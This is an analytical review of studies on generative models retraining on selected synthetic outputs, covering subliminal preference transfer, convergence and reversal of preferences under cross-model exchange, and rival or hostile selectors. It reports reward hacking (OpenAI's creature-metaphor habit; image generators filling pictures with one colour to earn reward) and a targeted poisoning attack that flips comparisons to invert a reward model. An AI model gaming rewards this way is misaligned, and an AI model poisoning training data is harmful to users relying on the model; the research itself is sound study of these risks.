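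Both studies used teachers and students with the same base model. The evidence on whether transfer requires this is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers, and OLMo students on numbers from Qwen teachers, and found no transfer in either direction. For example, a Qwen student chose tigers 8.4% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that liked tigers, and 2.6% of the time afterward. This result has practical relevance because the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 on many answers from Qwen models. Hidden preferences seem unlikely to have passed to Olmo 3 in this way, though visible habits of style could have.

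*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences passed between models without a shared base model. They passed between models of different sizes, which can't have started from the same weights, and between models trained on different collections of text. They also passed in both directions between OLMo-1B and Pythia-160M, a small open model with a different architecture but a similar tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). In other experiments, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families.

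Those further experiments used on-policy training, which usually means that the student writes text and learns from the teacher's guidance on it. This connects the two models more closely than training on published outputs does. The results may also be compatible with the failure between OLMo and Qwen if the effect depends on similar tokenizers rather than shared weights. In either case, the original condition now looks too strict as a general rule.

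Hidden transfer may also depend on the fine-tuning method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. If this is right, results from LoRA experiments may not apply to developers who adjust all of a model's weights. For now, the risk of hidden transfer is best established for developers who fine-tune copies of the same model on each other's outputs.

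### The goblins in OpenAI's models

A case from OpenAI shows how a habit can re-enter training data outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

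OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. During reinforcement learning, a reward meant to encourage a playful style had also favoured metaphors with creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same task. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

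The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions increased during training by nearly the same proportion as in Nerdy answers. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the reward made creature metaphors more common in the model's outputs, developers used some of those outputs as examples for supervised finetuning, and the next model became still more likely to produce them. The finetuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

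OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to keep these creatures out of its answers.

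This sequence is consistent with a habit passing from one model to the next through training data. However, OpenAI does not compare GPT-5.5 with a version trained without the goblin examples, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from them. The original reward also makes this a case of selection, unlike the exchange in Vu and colleagues' experiments. A competitor that trained on ChatGPT's answers during those months might have picked up the goblins too, but OpenAI investigated only its own models.

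## The case that exchange with selection can spread, cancel or reverse a preference

Exchange alone moves models toward their common average, and selection alone moves a model toward its users' preferences. When developers exchange selected outputs, each model also learns from the choices of another model's users. One model's preference can then spread to the other, or the preference of the other model's users can cancel or outweigh it.

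### Two models whose users disagree

Suppose half of all real pictures are warm, and models A and B each train on 50% real data and 50% selected pictures. Users compare two pictures at a time, with a reward gap of 1. A's users prefer warm pictures and B's users prefer cool ones. When A trains on B's pictures, it gets the ones that B's users kept, and the reverse. (This example is again a calculation from the K-way choice formula, not a published result.)

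Write a for the share of warm pictures among A's outputs and b for the share among B's. The warm shares among the pictures that users keep are then

$$a' = a + 0.462\,a(1-a), \qquad b' = b - 0.462\,b(1-b)$$

If c is the cross-model share, the warm share of the next version of A is

$$0.5 \cdot 0.5 + 0.5\left[(1-c)\,a' + c\,b'\right]$$

For B, a′ and b′ change places. The table shows where A settles.

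| Cross-model share | Warm pictures from A | If A's curated share rises to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 66% |
| 25% | 54% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 48% | 47% |
| 100% | 46% | 45% |

At a cross-model share of 50%, the two preferences cancel and both models match the real data. Above 50%, A makes fewer warm pictures than the real data contains, even though its users still prefer warm ones.

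In the last column, A's developers add more selected pictures from the same sources, so A's real-data share falls to 40%. This helps A's users if most of the selected pictures are A's own. It has no effect at a cross-model share of 50%, and above that it makes A even cooler. The selected pictures as a whole can be warmer or cooler than the real data, and adding more of them moves A further in that direction.

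This can happen even when B's pictures are a minority of A's curated data. If B trains on none of A's pictures, its output settles at 39% warm, and 28% of the pictures its users keep are warm. A's curated data is then cooler than the real data when B supplies more than about 34% of it.

Choosing more strictly has a different effect from training on more of the chosen pictures. If the reward gap for A's users were 3 instead of 1, A would settle at 50% instead of 46% even with full exchange, because B would receive warmer pictures from A and pass some of that warmth back. The result also depends on who chooses among the exchanged pictures. If each model's users chose from the other model's pictures themselves, A would settle at 56% with half exchange and 54% with full exchange, so in this mild example the exchange would weaken the preference without reversing it.

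If both groups prefer warm pictures, both models reach 61% whatever the cross-model share, because each gets the same kind of picture from either source. If only A's outputs are selected and each model takes half of its synthetic data from the other, both reach about 56%. The preference of A's users spreads to B, but A's excess over the real data falls from 11 points to 6. The exchange here divides roughly the same total drift between the two models.

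### When the two models settle

Zhang and colleagues analyse a general version of this loop, in which the training data can also include unselected outputs and the proportions can differ between the two models. For each model, the other model supplies the same share of the unselected data as of the selected data. Each model has its own users with their own reward, and its alignment is the average reward of its outputs on a fixed set of test inputs, which may differ from the training inputs.

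Zhang and colleagues prove that if the share of real data in each model's training data is above a threshold, the loop has exactly one stable point and approaches it from any starting point. The result holds whether the developers retrain at the same time or in turn. It assumes, among other things, that each model's training loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The losses of large neural networks don't have this shape.

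With the constants in the proof, the guarantee always requires more than 75% real data in each model's training set, and the minimum rises as selectors see more outputs at once. In the paper's image experiments, the models settled with 50% and even 40% real data, so the condition is stricter than necessary, as the 1/K rule was for a single model.

A second version of the theorem replaces the threshold with a condition on how far the training data shifts when the models change. If the data shifts little enough, the distance to the stable point shrinks by at least a constant factor every round. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, above the threshold, a model's alignment differs from what purely real data would give by at most a constant times the synthetic share of its training data. Real data therefore limits both how much users can gain from selection and how much they can lose from exchange.

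### How a change in one model comes back to it

At the stable point, the main question is what happens to a model's alignment if its developers add a little more curated data. Write h for A's curated share, and J_A and J_B for the two alignments. Zhang and colleagues derive

$$\frac{dJ_A}{dh} = \frac{1}{1-h}\left\langle \nabla J_A,\; S_A\,g \right\rangle, \qquad \frac{dJ_B}{dh} = \frac{1}{1-h}\left\langle \nabla J_B,\; S_B\,C\,g \right\rangle$$

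Here g is the direction in which the curated data alone would push A's parameters, and ∇J_A is the direction that would raise A's alignment fastest. The angle brackets mean the inner product, which is positive if two directions broadly agree and negative if they oppose each other.

The sensitivity matrix S_A converts the first push on A into the total change at the stable point, after B has learned from the changed A, A has learned from the changed B, and so on. The cross-influence matrix C converts a push on A into the resulting push on B. If the models exchange nothing, C is zero and S_A contains only A's response to its own data.

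In a single-model loop where selection directly serves the users' reward, g and ∇J_A point in almost the same direction, so more curation helps. With two models, more curation can fail to help for two reasons. The curated data may include so many outputs chosen by B's users that g points the wrong way, as in the table above. Or g may point the right way, but the repeated exchange strengthens its harmful side effects more than its benefits, an effect that enters the formula through S_A.

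Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with a text model and an image model that have two parameters each. More curated text pushes the text model in the direction (1, −1). The model's reward depends only on the first parameter, so this push alone should increase alignment. But after the exchange, the total change per unit of curation is (−0.5, −2.5), so alignment falls by half a unit.

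However, the models in this example would never settle at the stable point, even though the formula correctly describes how that point would shift. One full exchange multiplies any departure from the point by a matrix with eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches particular directions) of about 0.78 and −1.64. A departure in the second direction grows by 64% and changes sign with every exchange, so repeated training moves the models further away.

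### A reversal in a loop that settles

A small change to the example removes this problem. Suppose A draws pictures, B writes captions for them, and A's next version learns partly from those captions. The captions describe how detailed a picture is but not its colours. A's users value each unit of detail at 1 and each unit of warmth at 2. The pictures they keep are one unit warmer than the rest but one unit less detailed, perhaps because A draws sunsets with little in them. (This example, too, is an illustration.)

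If A trains without B, each unit of curation changes its alignment by −1 + 2 = +1. Now suppose 80% of any change in detail returns to A through B's captions, but none of the change in warmth. The coupling matrix M and the sensitivity matrix are then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_A = (I-M)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each pass through the loop removes 0.8 times as much detail as the pass before, so the total loss levels off at 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 units, while the gain in warmth remains 1 unit. Alignment therefore changes by −5 + 2 = −3 per unit of curation.

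Early measurements would be misleading. The change in alignment is +1 after the first round, +0.2 after the second and −0.44 after the third, so a developer who stopped after one or two rounds would conclude that the extra curation had worked. If only half of the change in detail came back, the benefit and the harm would eventually cancel.

Reversals of this kind need fairly strong coupling. In a system this simple, the condition that guarantees convergence limits a full exchange to returning at most a sixteenth of any change. An exchange that weak can reverse a helpful push only if the push was already almost at right angles to what the users want. The example above converges without meeting the condition. So the theorem covers few of the loops in which S_A causes a reversal, though such loops can exist. The other kind of reversal, where A's curated data contains too many of B's users' choices,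 doesn't need such strong coupling.

Zhang and colleagues also give a test for when more curation is certain to help. The angle between the two directions must be within a limit that depends on the coupling. In their text and image example, the angle is 45 degrees and the limit is about 4. Even for models that exchange nothing, the limit is never above 45 degrees, although in the simplest such case more curation helps at any angle below 90. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that curation will backfire.

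A simulation tested the formula itself, using models with 24 parameters each, arranged in twelve pairs. Each pair of parameters had its own coupling strength and rotation, so a push on one model reached the other at an angle. The changes in alignment matched the predictions, and estimates became more accurate as the sample size grew from 4 to 64.

More curation for the first model raised its alignment with its own users at both of the couplings examined closely, one weak and one strong. It raised the second model's alignment with its users when the coupling was weak but lowered it when the coupling was strong. The initial effect favoured both groups of users in every case, so the second group's loss under strong coupling is the clearest evidence for the effect of repeated exchange.

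### Warm and cool pictures in the laboratory

In a test with real image generators, Zhang and colleagues trained two models on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. One model's selector preferred warm pictures, with a reward based on how much of the picture was strong red, orange or yellow. The other's preferred cool pictures, with a reward based on how much was strong cyan or blue. A small penalty discouraged colours far from those of the original photographs.

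In each round, both models trained on 8,000 pictures, half real and half curated. The researchers then repeated the loop with 2,000 extra curated pictures per round for the warm model, which raised its curated share from 50% to 60%. They did this in six settings, A1 to A6, which differed only in the cross-model shares. The last column of the table shows how the extra pictures affected the warm model's reward after 54 rounds.

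| Setting | Warm model's share from the cool model | Cool model's share from the warm model | Warm model's reward with more curation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | None | 100% | Rose |
| A2 | 20% | At least 40% | Rose |
| A3 | Up to 30% | At least 40% | Rose |
| A4 | Higher than in A3 | Lower than in A3 | Fell |
| A5 | 20% | 30% | Rose |
| A6 | 70% | 80% | Hardly changed |

The reward rose as long as the warm model took no more than 30% of its synthetic data from the cool model. It fell in A4, where the warm model took more from the cool model and gave less back. The calculation with A and B similarly gives a reversal above 34% if B takes nothing from A. The experiment used different rewards, so the two figures may be close by coincidence.

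A2 and A5 show that the return flow matters. In both, the warm model took 20% of its synthetic data from the cool model, but extra curation helped the warm model more in A2. The cool model relied more on the warm model in A2, so the pictures it sent back conflicted less with the warm preference.

The cool model did badly, with rewards close to or below zero, whenever it took at least 40% of its synthetic data from the warm model. In A1, where it took all of its synthetic data from the warm model, its pictures gradually turned warm, and did so sooner when the warm model trained on more curated data. In A4, the same increase in curated data raised the cool model's reward and lowered the warm model's. Both changes make sense if the extra data contained many cool pictures, which would have made the warm model and the pictures it passed on cooler.

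In A6, the colours swung between warm and cool over the rounds and then settled near those of the real photographs. Zhang and colleagues explain that neither model could reliably supply pictures that the other's selector favoured, so the choices became almost random. The calculation with A and B also produces swings when the models exchange most of their data. With full exchange, A's warm share starts at 50%, falls to 44%, rises to 47% and settles at 46%.

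The extra curated pictures also cut the warm model's real-data share from 50% to 40%. This was unavoidable because the training data contained no unselected outputs for the curated ones to replace. The theorem assumes the same kind of change, so the experiment is a fair test of it. But the fall in A4 shows only that replacing real data with a certain mixture of curated pictures reduced the reward, not that stricter selection would have done so. In the calculation above, stricter selection helped A's users.

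In A1 and A5, more and more of the pictures turned into blurry fields of nearly uniform colour in which the original object was no longer recognizable, because filling the whole picture with one colour was the easiest way to earn the reward. Real users would soon stop choosing such pictures. Zhang and colleagues reasonably call their experiments stress tests and existence proofs. A4 refutes the general rule that more curation always improves a model for its users, but it doesn't show how often the rule fails.

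### A conflict that the usual test misses

Conflicting preferences can also have little effect on the outputs users care about. Suppose one model's users favour pictures of brightly coloured flowers, and a second model, whose users prefer cool colours, trains on those pictures. If the second model's users never ask for flowers, the bright colours may not bother them. Zhang and colleagues call this preference domain mismatch, since the preference affects a domain the model's evaluation doesn't cover.

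The test used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B. One had to summarize long news articles in a single short sentence, and the other had to paraphrase short texts without changing their length much. In the most extreme arrangement, each copy trained only on the other's data, with no real data, so the summarizer trained on short texts and the paraphraser on long articles.

Each copy's reward hardly changed on its own task, but it rose when the researchers tested that copy on the other's inputs and still scored it by its own standard. The summarizer, for example, got better at shortening texts that were already short. The ordinary evaluation therefore did not detect most of the change from training.

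Neither copy became noticeably worse at its own task, so this experiment doesn't show a preference reversing. It does suggest that a developer could wrongly conclude that exchanged data is harmless, because the effect would appear only if users later gave the model a different kind of input. The rewards were simple formulas based on features such as length, copied phrases and contractions, so they may have missed changes in quality that a reader would notice.

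Developers can't easily use the theory to predict such effects either. Calculating S_A and C for a large model would require accurate estimates of how millions or billions of parameters affect one another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it is more practical to change the curated share slightly, retrain and measure how both models respond. The formula describes only small changes around a stable point, so it might not hold for a large increase in curation. The analysis also assumes unlimited training data, so it leaves out the random errors that finite samples add in every round.

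### A text model and an image model that train each other

*Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (Gao and Li, 2025) studies those random errors in a text model that writes captions and an image model that draws a picture for each caption. The text model chooses from a fixed list of captions, each with its own probability. For each caption, the image model samples from a bell curve in several dimensions, with an average picture and a spread around it.

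To update the text model, the algorithm samples N captions and generates a picture for each. It then calculates how likely each caption on the list is to have produced each picture, and averages these probabilities to get the new caption probabilities. To update the image model, it fits a new bell curve to the pictures generated for each caption. Gao and Li compare this to a social media platform where one model suggests hashtags and another makes pictures for them. But their equations don't include users' preferences for some pictures over others, so chance alone decides which captions become more common.

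If the image model never changes, the text model eventually produces a single caption, unless the pictures for all captions look the same. On average, each update reduces variety, measured as the probability that two randomly drawn captions differ, by at most a fraction 1/N. The loss can be much slower if the pictures for different captions overlap, because each picture then counts partly toward several captions, which reduces the effect of chance in sampling.

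If the text model never changes, the pictures for each caption become more and more alike. One update multiplies their spread by about

$$1 - \frac{d+1}{8(N+1)\,p}$$

where d is the number of dimensions and p is the caption's probability. With two dimensions and 1,000 samples, the spread for a caption with a probability of 34% halves in about 630 updates. For a caption with a probability of 6%, it halves in about 110, because fewer of the samples show that caption. Simulations averaged over 100 runs were close to this formula.

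When both models train, each speeds up the other's loss of variety. As the pictures for each caption become more alike, the text model identifies more reliably which caption produced a picture. Nearly all the credit for each picture then goes to one caption, and the caption probabilities drift at close to the maximum rate. Captions that become rare by chance get fewer pictures, so their pictures lose variety even faster. In the simulations, the captions lost variety sooner when the image model was updated more times between text model updates.

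Mutual training therefore does not always reduce drift. In the example of A and B, exchange reduced it because the two groups of users had opposite preferences. In Gao and Li's system, each model sharpens the feedback the other receives, even though users have no preference. If users did prefer a rare caption, random losses could remove it before selection made it common.

Outside material prevents a complete collapse. Gao and Li added a new caption in a random 5% of rounds and gave it a fixed share of the total probability. With a 10% share and 1,000 samples per update, their theorem guarantees that two random captions will differ at least 18% of the time on average in the long run. With a 1% share, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 2%. In simulations of the image model, adding one outside picture to 1,000 generated ones preserved some variety, and adding more kept the average picture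 closer to the original.

### More than two models

In practice, many models may learn from one another, directly or through intermediaries. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) represents them as a network. An arrow from one model to another means that the second trains on the first one's outputs, with no selection among them. Each arrow's weight is the fraction of the receiving model's synthetic data that comes from the sender.

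Wei and colleagues' condition for stability combines these weights with an amplification factor β for each model. This factor measures how strongly retraining magnifies a disturbance in the model's synthetic data, and it rises with the amount of synthetic data. They multiply each weight along a closed loop of arrows by the receiving model's β and take the geometric mean of the results. If this mean reaches 1 for even one loop, the guarantee of stability fails for the whole network. The length of a loop makes no difference if the mean is the same.

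The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still be stable. Checking the loops one at a time is not enough to establish the guarantee. Suppose each of four models has a β of 1.2 and takes a quarter of its synthetic data from each model, including itself. Every loop then has an average of 0.3, but their combined effect is 1.2, so the guarantee fails.

The shape of the network also affects how alike the models become. If the exchange is symmetric, each model has the same ratio λ of synthetic to real data, and training is accurate, Wei and colleagues prove that

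$$D_{\text{out}} \;\leq\; \frac{D_{\text{data}}}{(1+\lambda\mu_2)^2}$$

D_data measures how much the models' real datasets differ from one another, and D_out does the same for their outputs. μ₂ is the network's algebraic connectivity, which is low if the models form groups with few links between them.

For four models that mix their outputs evenly, μ₂ is 1. If half the data is real, λ is also 1, so at most a quarter of the original variance between models remains. If the four models instead form two pairs, each model might take 45% of its synthetic data from itself, 45% from its partner and 5% from each of the other two. Then μ₂ is only 0.2, and up to 69% of the variance can remain. The members of a pair become similar, but the two pairs stay fairly distinct.

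Suppose that in these two networks only the first model's users select, with a mild preference for warm pictures, and that half of the real pictures are warm. By the same arithmetic as before, if the four models mix evenly, they all settle at about 53% warm. In the network of two pairs, the first model and its partner settle at about 55%, and the other two at about 51%. A single model training alone would reach 61%. Summed across the models, the excess over 50% is 11 or 12 points in each case, so a larger network spreads the preference to more models but weakens it in each one.

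If all four groups of users select and three of them prefer warm pictures, mixing their models' outputs evenly brings every model to about 56%, including the one whose users prefer cool pictures. That model would have settled at 39% on its own. The exchange would leave its users worse off, although they made the same kind of choice in every round.

Wei and colleagues tested their theory on four image generators of different designs, without selection. When all four had the full CIFAR-10 collection as real data, image quality fell as the share of synthetic data rose, in every network they tried. In a second experiment, one generator had pictures of all ten classes, while the others had only two or three classes each. More synthetic data and denser exchange generally made the generators' outputs more alike.

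The generators that trained in isolation were an exception. Differences between them persisted or grew, partly because their outputs deteriorated in different ways, so a high diversity score was not always a good sign. Shorter loops seemed to protect image quality in the CIFAR-10 runs but sometimes led to faster instability in a simpler test with clusters of points. Each CIFAR-10 setting had only one run, so small differences between networks may be due to chance.

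These experiments don't show whether preferences reverse more often in larger networks. Zhang and colleagues expect that they might, because a change in one model can return to it by more indirect routes. The arithmetic for four models gives some reason to doubt this, since mixing the data evenly also dilutes each group's preference. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how exchange is concentrated in the network and whether the models that supply most of the data have users with similar tastes.

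## Who selects: rival, hostile and changing preferences

In the loops described so far, one group of users with a fixed preference selected from each model's outputs. Commercial models have more selectors. Developers filter outputs with a reward model, users share the ones they like, and a competitor might pay some users to choose badly. People's tastes can also change as they see more of a model's outputs. What survives many rounds then depends on how all these choices combine.

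### Two groups that share the choices

Suppose that some users prefer warm pictures and others prefer cool ones, and that one person makes each choice. Falahati and colleagues analysed this case in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. A share q of the choices comes from one group and the rest from the other, so one round of selection and training gives

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[q\,H_1(x) + (1-q)\,H_2(x)\right]$$

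H₁ and H₂ are the factor H calculated with each group's reward. For very large K, the favourites of both groups can provably survive without any real data if they are distinct enough and neither group is too small.

When a favourite is rare, it gains more from its supporters than it loses from its opponents, so it can survive. With a reward gap of 1 and very large K, selection by people who like warmth makes rare warm pictures 2.7 times as common, while selection by people who dislike it makes them 0.37 times as common. If the groups are equal in size, the average is 1.54, so warm pictures spread. Once they make up half of the output, the factors are 1.46 and 0.54, which average 1, and the growth stops.

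The table shows where the share of warm pictures settles if both kinds are present at the start. (These are calculations from the formula, with equally strong preferences in both groups.)

| Choices made by people who like warmth | K = 2, gap 1 | K = 4, gap 1 | Very large K, gap 1 | Very large K, gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stays as it was | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 100% | 71% | 61% | 55% |
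| 60% | 100% | 93% | 72% | 60% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 70% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

When people compare only two pictures at a time, the larger group's favourite completely replaces the smaller group's. Stronger preferences don't help the smaller group, because when people choose among K pictures, no output can become more than K times as common in one round. If each group always rejects the other's favourite, a group needs to make more than 1/K of the choices to keep its own. That threshold is a quarter when users choose among four pictures and half when they compare pairs.

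Falahati and colleagues describe the outcome as a Nash bargain, which here means the division that maximizes the product of the two groups' gains, weighted by their shares of the choices. The last column of the table fits this description well. But when the preference is mild, a group that makes 70% of the choices ends up with 93% of the pictures, so the smaller group gets much less than the bargain would give it.

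Their experiments on CIFAR-10 also suggest that a minority's favourite can disappear abruptly. They repeated the airplane experiment of Ferbach and colleagues, but made each choice using one of several rewards, each favouring a different class. They measured variety as entropy, which can be converted to an equivalent number of equally common classes. This number was three with two rewards used equally often, and 5.4 with five. When two rewards were used in a 60:40 split, it fell to 2.2. With a 70:30 split, it was barely above one, about the same as with a single reward, although outputs divided 70:30 between two classes would have given 1.8.

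The favourites also have to be far enough apart for the model to keep producing both. When Falahati and colleagues moved two preferred points on a plane closer together, the model eventually stopped producing two clusters and instead produced outputs between the two points. In a test with GPT-2, where two selectors preferred texts of different lengths, the lengths of the model's texts stayed more varied when the preferred lengths were further apart.

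### Tastes that vary from one output to the next

Disagreement doesn't always preserve variety. Zhao and colleagues add a random term ε to the reward of each output in each choice, to represent differences between people as well as one person's changing judgment. For very large K, the selection then depends on

$$Q(x) = e^{r(x)}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\varepsilon(x)}\right]$$

Without real data, the outputs with the highest Q take over. If the random term has the same distribution for every output, these are the outputs with the highest reward. The noise may still slow their takeover. For example, if each picture's reward goes up or down by 2 at random and K = 2, a warm picture would beat a cool one 63% of the time instead of 73%. With very large K, the noise would make no difference.

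Divisive outputs have an advantage, because the people who love them choose them very often, while the people who hate them can only pass them over. A picture that everyone values at 1 has a Q of 2.7. If half the people value a picture at 3 and the other half at −1, the average is also 1, but Q is 10.2, the same as if everyone had valued it at 2.3.

In Zhao and colleagues' model, the random term for each picture is independent of the others, so no selector likes warm pictures in general. These selectors therefore don't protect a rare favourite as two consistent groups can. If warm and cool pictures have the same Q, their shares don't change, but even a small difference in Q eventually determines which kind wins. A minority taste therefore survives only if enough people hold it consistently.

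### An owner and then the public

Selectors can also act one after the other. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which a model's owner selects outputs and trains the next model on them. The public then selects from the new model's outputs, for example by sharing or upvoting them, and these selections join the dataset for later rounds. Over time, real data becomes a negligible part of that dataset.

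Falahati and colleagues describe three outcomes. If the owner and the public have the same favourites, only those survive, in the same proportions as in the first model's output. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. If they have no favourites in common, only the owner's survive, and the public only influences which of these remain. Falahati and colleagues attribute this to the owner's advantage in selecting first. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, a thesis on both ways of combining preferences, Falahati (2026) also concludes that the order of selection plays a critical role.

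A simple calculation supports the first two outcomes but not the third. Suppose that both selections affect the next model, that training is perfect and that K is very large. Each round then multiplies an output's probability by e^{r_O(x)} for the owner and by e^{r_P(x)} for the public, so after t rounds

$$p_t(x) \;\propto\; p_0(x)\,e^{t\,\left(r_O(x)+r_P(x)\right)}$$

The output with the highest summed reward takes over. Outputs that both sides rank highest have the highest possible sum, so they win if there are any. If there are none, the winner may be a compromise. Suppose the owner values sunsets at 3, landscapes at 2 and portraits at 0, while the public values portraits at 3, landscapes at 2 and sunsets at 0. Landscapes, which neither side likes best, have a sum of 4, and the others have 3. If all three are equally common at the start, landscapes make up 91% of the output after three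 rounds.

The order of selection does not affect this result, because multiplication gives the same answer in either order. Even for small K, if the owner and the public take turns, the loop is the same whoever begins, apart from the first step.

The owner's priority comes from the equations in *The Alignment Game*, which make each new model equal to the owner's selection from the previous model's outputs. The public's selection enters the dataset, but the next round starts from the model's outputs, which the equations treat as equivalent to the dataset. Taken literally, the equations mean the public never affects the model, so it couldn't choose among the owner's favourites either. The stated outcome would need a further assumption, such as an owner who selects much more strictly than the public. In the example, sunsets would win only if the owner's selection were more than twice as strong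 as the public's.

The experiments don't settle the question. In one, the owner and the public each preferred points inside their own circle on a plane, and the circles did not overlap. Falahati and colleagues report that the points gathered in the part of the owner's circle that the public liked best. But the sum of the two rewards they used is equally high at the facing edges of the two circles, so a small advantage for either side could decide the result. The owner had such an advantage because it was more selective, keeping 100 of at least 1,000 points in each round while the public kept 50 of 200.

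In a second experiment, GPT-2 wrote short responses for an owner and a public that preferred different lengths. The public preferred five or six words, but the paper gives the owner's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. The average length settled at around four words. This is within the owner's range, as the theory predicts, if that range was three to four words, but it is a compromise between the owner and the public if the range was one to three.

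### Three properties that may conflict

Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem for an owner and a public with different favourites. According to the theorem, the loop can't have all of the following properties:

- It preserves some outputs that only the owner ranks highest and some that only the public ranks highest.
- It treats the two sides equally, so that exchanging their preferences would not change the result.
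- It reaches the same result from any first model that can produce every output.

They describe this as a limit on every recursive mechanism based on Bradley-Terry choices, but that seems too broad. Suppose every picture is either warm or cool, K is very large, and two groups each make half of the choices, as in the table above. The model settles at 50% warm from any mixed start. Both favourites survive and swapping the groups changes nothing, so this loop has all three properties. The theorem is better read as a result about sequential selection, where the surviving outputs are those that do best in both stages or those the owner prefers.

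It also depends on real data disappearing. If a fixed share of each round's data is real, no type of output found in the real data can vanish, and with enough real data the result does not depend on the first model. A developer therefore has more options than the theorem implies.

According to another theorem in the paper, neither side gains by misrepresenting its preferences. This would be false if the two sides' rewards were added together. In the example with three kinds of picture, the owner could act as if it valued sunsets at 5, which would raise the total for sunsets to 5 and make them win. Companies and users who share influence over a model may therefore have good reason to exaggerate.

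### Hostile selectors

Some selectors may choose badly on purpose. Wei and Zhang consider a company that pays people to use a rival's model and select outputs that the rival's real users would dislike. The company can estimate those users' preferences by asking its own customers, since both companies serve similar people.

Suppose a fraction φ of the choices is hostile and follows another reward, r̃. For very large K, Wei and Zhang's update changes the average of e^r for honest users by

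$$(1-\varphi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\left[e^{r}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_t\left[e^{r}\right]} \;+\; \varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t\left(e^{r},e^{\tilde r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_t\left[e^{\tilde r}\right]}$$

The first term is the gain from honest choices. The second is negative if the hostile selectors tend to reward what honest users dislike, and the average falls if this loss exceeds the gain. In the table above, when the reward gap is 1, people who like warmth win completely if they make 80% of the choices, so hostile selectors with the opposite preference who made the other 20% could slow them but not stop them.

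In Wei and Zhang's experiments, however, flipping the recorded preference in 20% of the paired comparisons used to train the reward model was enough to reverse the result. They chose the pairs that would do the most damage. They kept the ranking of CIFAR-10 classes from their honest runs, with rewards from 10 for airplanes down to 1 for trucks. In each round, the reward model selected 25,000 of the generator's 50,000 images for training. The generator came to produce mostly horses, ships and trucks, the three classes that users liked least.

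The attack was so effective because it changed the reward model, which selects all of the training images. The reward model learns from the comparisons, so a few misleading ones can affect every choice it makes. Hostile users who picked bad training images directly would affect only their own choices. A company that trains directly on the images its users keep should therefore be less vulnerable than one that uses their choices to train a reward model.

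It also mattered which comparisons the attackers changed. When Wei and Zhang reversed 20% of them at random, the model still produced a fair number of airplanes and cars. Random reversals should weaken a preference without turning it around. For example, an option that wins 73% of honest comparisons would still win 64% after 20% were reversed. But in one run the average reward kept rising in the later rounds, while in another it gradually fell.

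After one round, the average reward was 6.36 with honest selection and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five versions of the targeted attack. The average would be 5.5 if all ten classes were equally common, so the first round of each attack did little more than cancel the effect of honest selection, and most of the damage built up in later rounds. On CIFAR-100, the attack also made the less preferred classes more common, and the average reward fell steadily.

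Wei and Zhang also tested whether real data could protect the model. They mixed it with the manipulated images in several proportions, and the classes moved closer to their shares in the real data. They concluded that a limited amount of real data is not enough protection, because the model still did not produce what its users preferred.

This is a demanding test, because real data pulls a model away from its users' preferences even when every selector is honest. Real data does help if the developer mainly wants to avoid extreme results. If a model trained perfectly on data that was half real, at least 5% of its images would still be airplanes under any attack. But the model can't learn from real data what honest users want.

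Wei and Zhang point out that a filter that removes unusual preferences as suspicious could also discard the genuine choices of minority groups. Their attack also included a penalty for differing too much from honest preferences, to make it harder to detect. However, the attackers knew how many of their changes would succeed, which a real competitor might not.

### Preferences that follow the model

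Even honest users may not keep the same preferences for long. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei and colleagues point to experiments in which people's opinions shifted after they used biased AI writing assistants. They represent users' preferences as a vector w, a list of numbers for how much users like each feature of an output. After every round, the preferences move a little toward the average features of the new model's outputs:

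$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}$$

Here φ̄ is the list of average features, and β determines how quickly tastes change. An output's reward depends on how well its features match w. The choice sharpness τ multiplies every reward, so a higher τ makes users choose their favourites more consistently.

A small lead can now grow even if users have no preference at the start. Suppose a model makes 60% warm and 40% cool pictures, and its users like both equally. In each round, their reward gap moves a tenth of the way toward the difference between the two shares, which is 0.2 at first. With very large K and a sharpness of 1, warm pictures make up 80% of the output after ten rounds and 96% after fifteen. Had the model started with 40% warm pictures, cool ones would have taken over instead. (This is an illustration calculated from the update rules.)

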